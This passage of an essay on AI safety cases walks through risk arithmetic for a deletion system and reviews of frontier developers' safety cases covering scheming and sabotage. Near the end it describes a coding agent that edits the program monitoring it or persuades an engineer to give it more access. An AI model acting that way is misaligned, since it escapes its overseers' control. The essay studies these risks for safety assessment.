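Experience with earlier models suggests that if the bound is wrong, the system would make one wrong deletion in 10,000 requests. With that figure, the argument-failure formula gives an overall rate of about six per million, nearly 60 times the limit, and reducing the calculated rate wouldn't bring it below the limit.

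So the company runs a million tests on recent requests and finds no wrong deletions. Given a probability of 16 in 17 that the bound holds, conservative Bayesian inference puts the expected rate of wrong deletions at no more than about three in 100 million, a third of what the company can tolerate. The company no longer needs the figure of one in 10,000 for ordinary requests.

That figure still applies to the new kinds of request, which neither the tests nor the track record cover. If these requests make up 2% of the total, they add two wrong deletions per million requests, which is 20 times the limit, so the case fails again. The company changes the software to keep deleted records for 30 days. If customers notice in time to recover 99 of every 100 wrongly deleted records, permanent losses fall to about two per 100 million requests, and the company can release the system.

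A reviewer should remove the derivation and see whether the decision changes. After the same tests, an assessor with no theory and no prior opinion would expect about one wrong deletion per million ordinary requests. Accounting for the new requests and the recovery period, permanent losses come to about three in 100 million, which is still acceptable. The derivation made almost no difference, so the reviewer can spend the time on the recovery system instead.

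If nobody could undo a deletion and only one request in 2,000 was of a new kind, the total would be about eight in 100 million with the derivation, just inside the limit, and about ten times the limit without it. Doubling the doubt about the bound, from 1 in 17 to 2 in 17, would push the total over the limit, so the reviewer should examine the 50 earlier estimates closely and especially check whether those networks resembled this one.

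### What companies and their reviewers do

No AI company's published safety argument yet contains a calculation like this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and describes them as unlikely to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power soon, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

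The guidelines mostly concern who may object and what happens then. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

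The dissenting report is an organized search for defeaters. It resembles the "risk case", an argument for danger that Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Even so, a written attack on the argument seems a sensible precaution against what they call "paper safety", where a safety case is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision. The precaution would be better if the dissenter came from outside the team.

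In its 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argues that a model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme. Barrett led an external review of that case in 2026, and it became a starting point for the robot-company exercise. An argument from inability won't carry over to the next model if that model has the missing ability. It also covers only the model, while customers have to assess the model together with their own products and staff. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from "component" safety cases they could build on, but that frontier developers don't currently supply them.

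Reviews by the evaluation group METR show how much recent judgements of low risk depend on the models' limited capabilities. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low. It thought the model might be doing misaligned reasoning that the tests had missed, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or the alignment training.

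In the argument-failure formula, limited capability lowers the chance of disaster if the argument for alignment is unsound. Suppose the argument has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a misaligned model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.03%. If a later, more capable model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when misaligned, the total rises to 3%, although nothing about its alignment has changed. The developer therefore needs much better evidence of alignment before the next large gain in capability.

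Evidence about capability can be thin as well. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests no longer showed where its limits were. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. Even if 16 people chosen at random all gave the same answer, about 17% of their colleagues could still disagree. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

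How much a review adds depends on what the reviewers saw. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but it will share any factual errors in the report. METR had extensive non-public data for the November review, so its agreement is better evidence that the facts were right.

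### Whether the method needs a science of agents first

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that developers can't simply borrow the methods of safety engineering. An engineer first draws a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts the designer controls, and then states the conditions in which it will operate. Long thinks that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems that researchers study in agent foundations, the basic theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

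A coding agent shows why this is plausible. If it can edit the program that monitors it, or persuade an engineer to give it more access, the boundary drawn at the start no longer separates what it controls from what it doesn't. It also chooses many of its own subtasks, so it partly determines its inputs. Its behaviour may therefore invalidate a derivation that assumes a fixed distribution of inputs.

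*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an earlier paper, partly answers Long. It applied three systems-safety methods to a coding agent used inside an AI company and identified hazardous scenarios that current frameworks don't address. A lack of public information about the company's operations limited the analysis. More disclosure would have taken it further, without any new theory of agency. But the paper doesn't attempt a definitive assessment of the risk, so it answers Long better on finding hazards than on estimating their probability.

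To estimate the risk, a developer can treat the unsolved problem as a defeater. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the boundary is wrong in a way that matters, and a 1% chance of serious harm if it is. This problem alone then adds 2 in 1,000 to the estimated risk of serious harm, which is far too much for most catastrophic risks. Until the science improves, the developer can reduce the 1% by removing permissions that would let the agent do lasting damage, provided the agent can't regain them.
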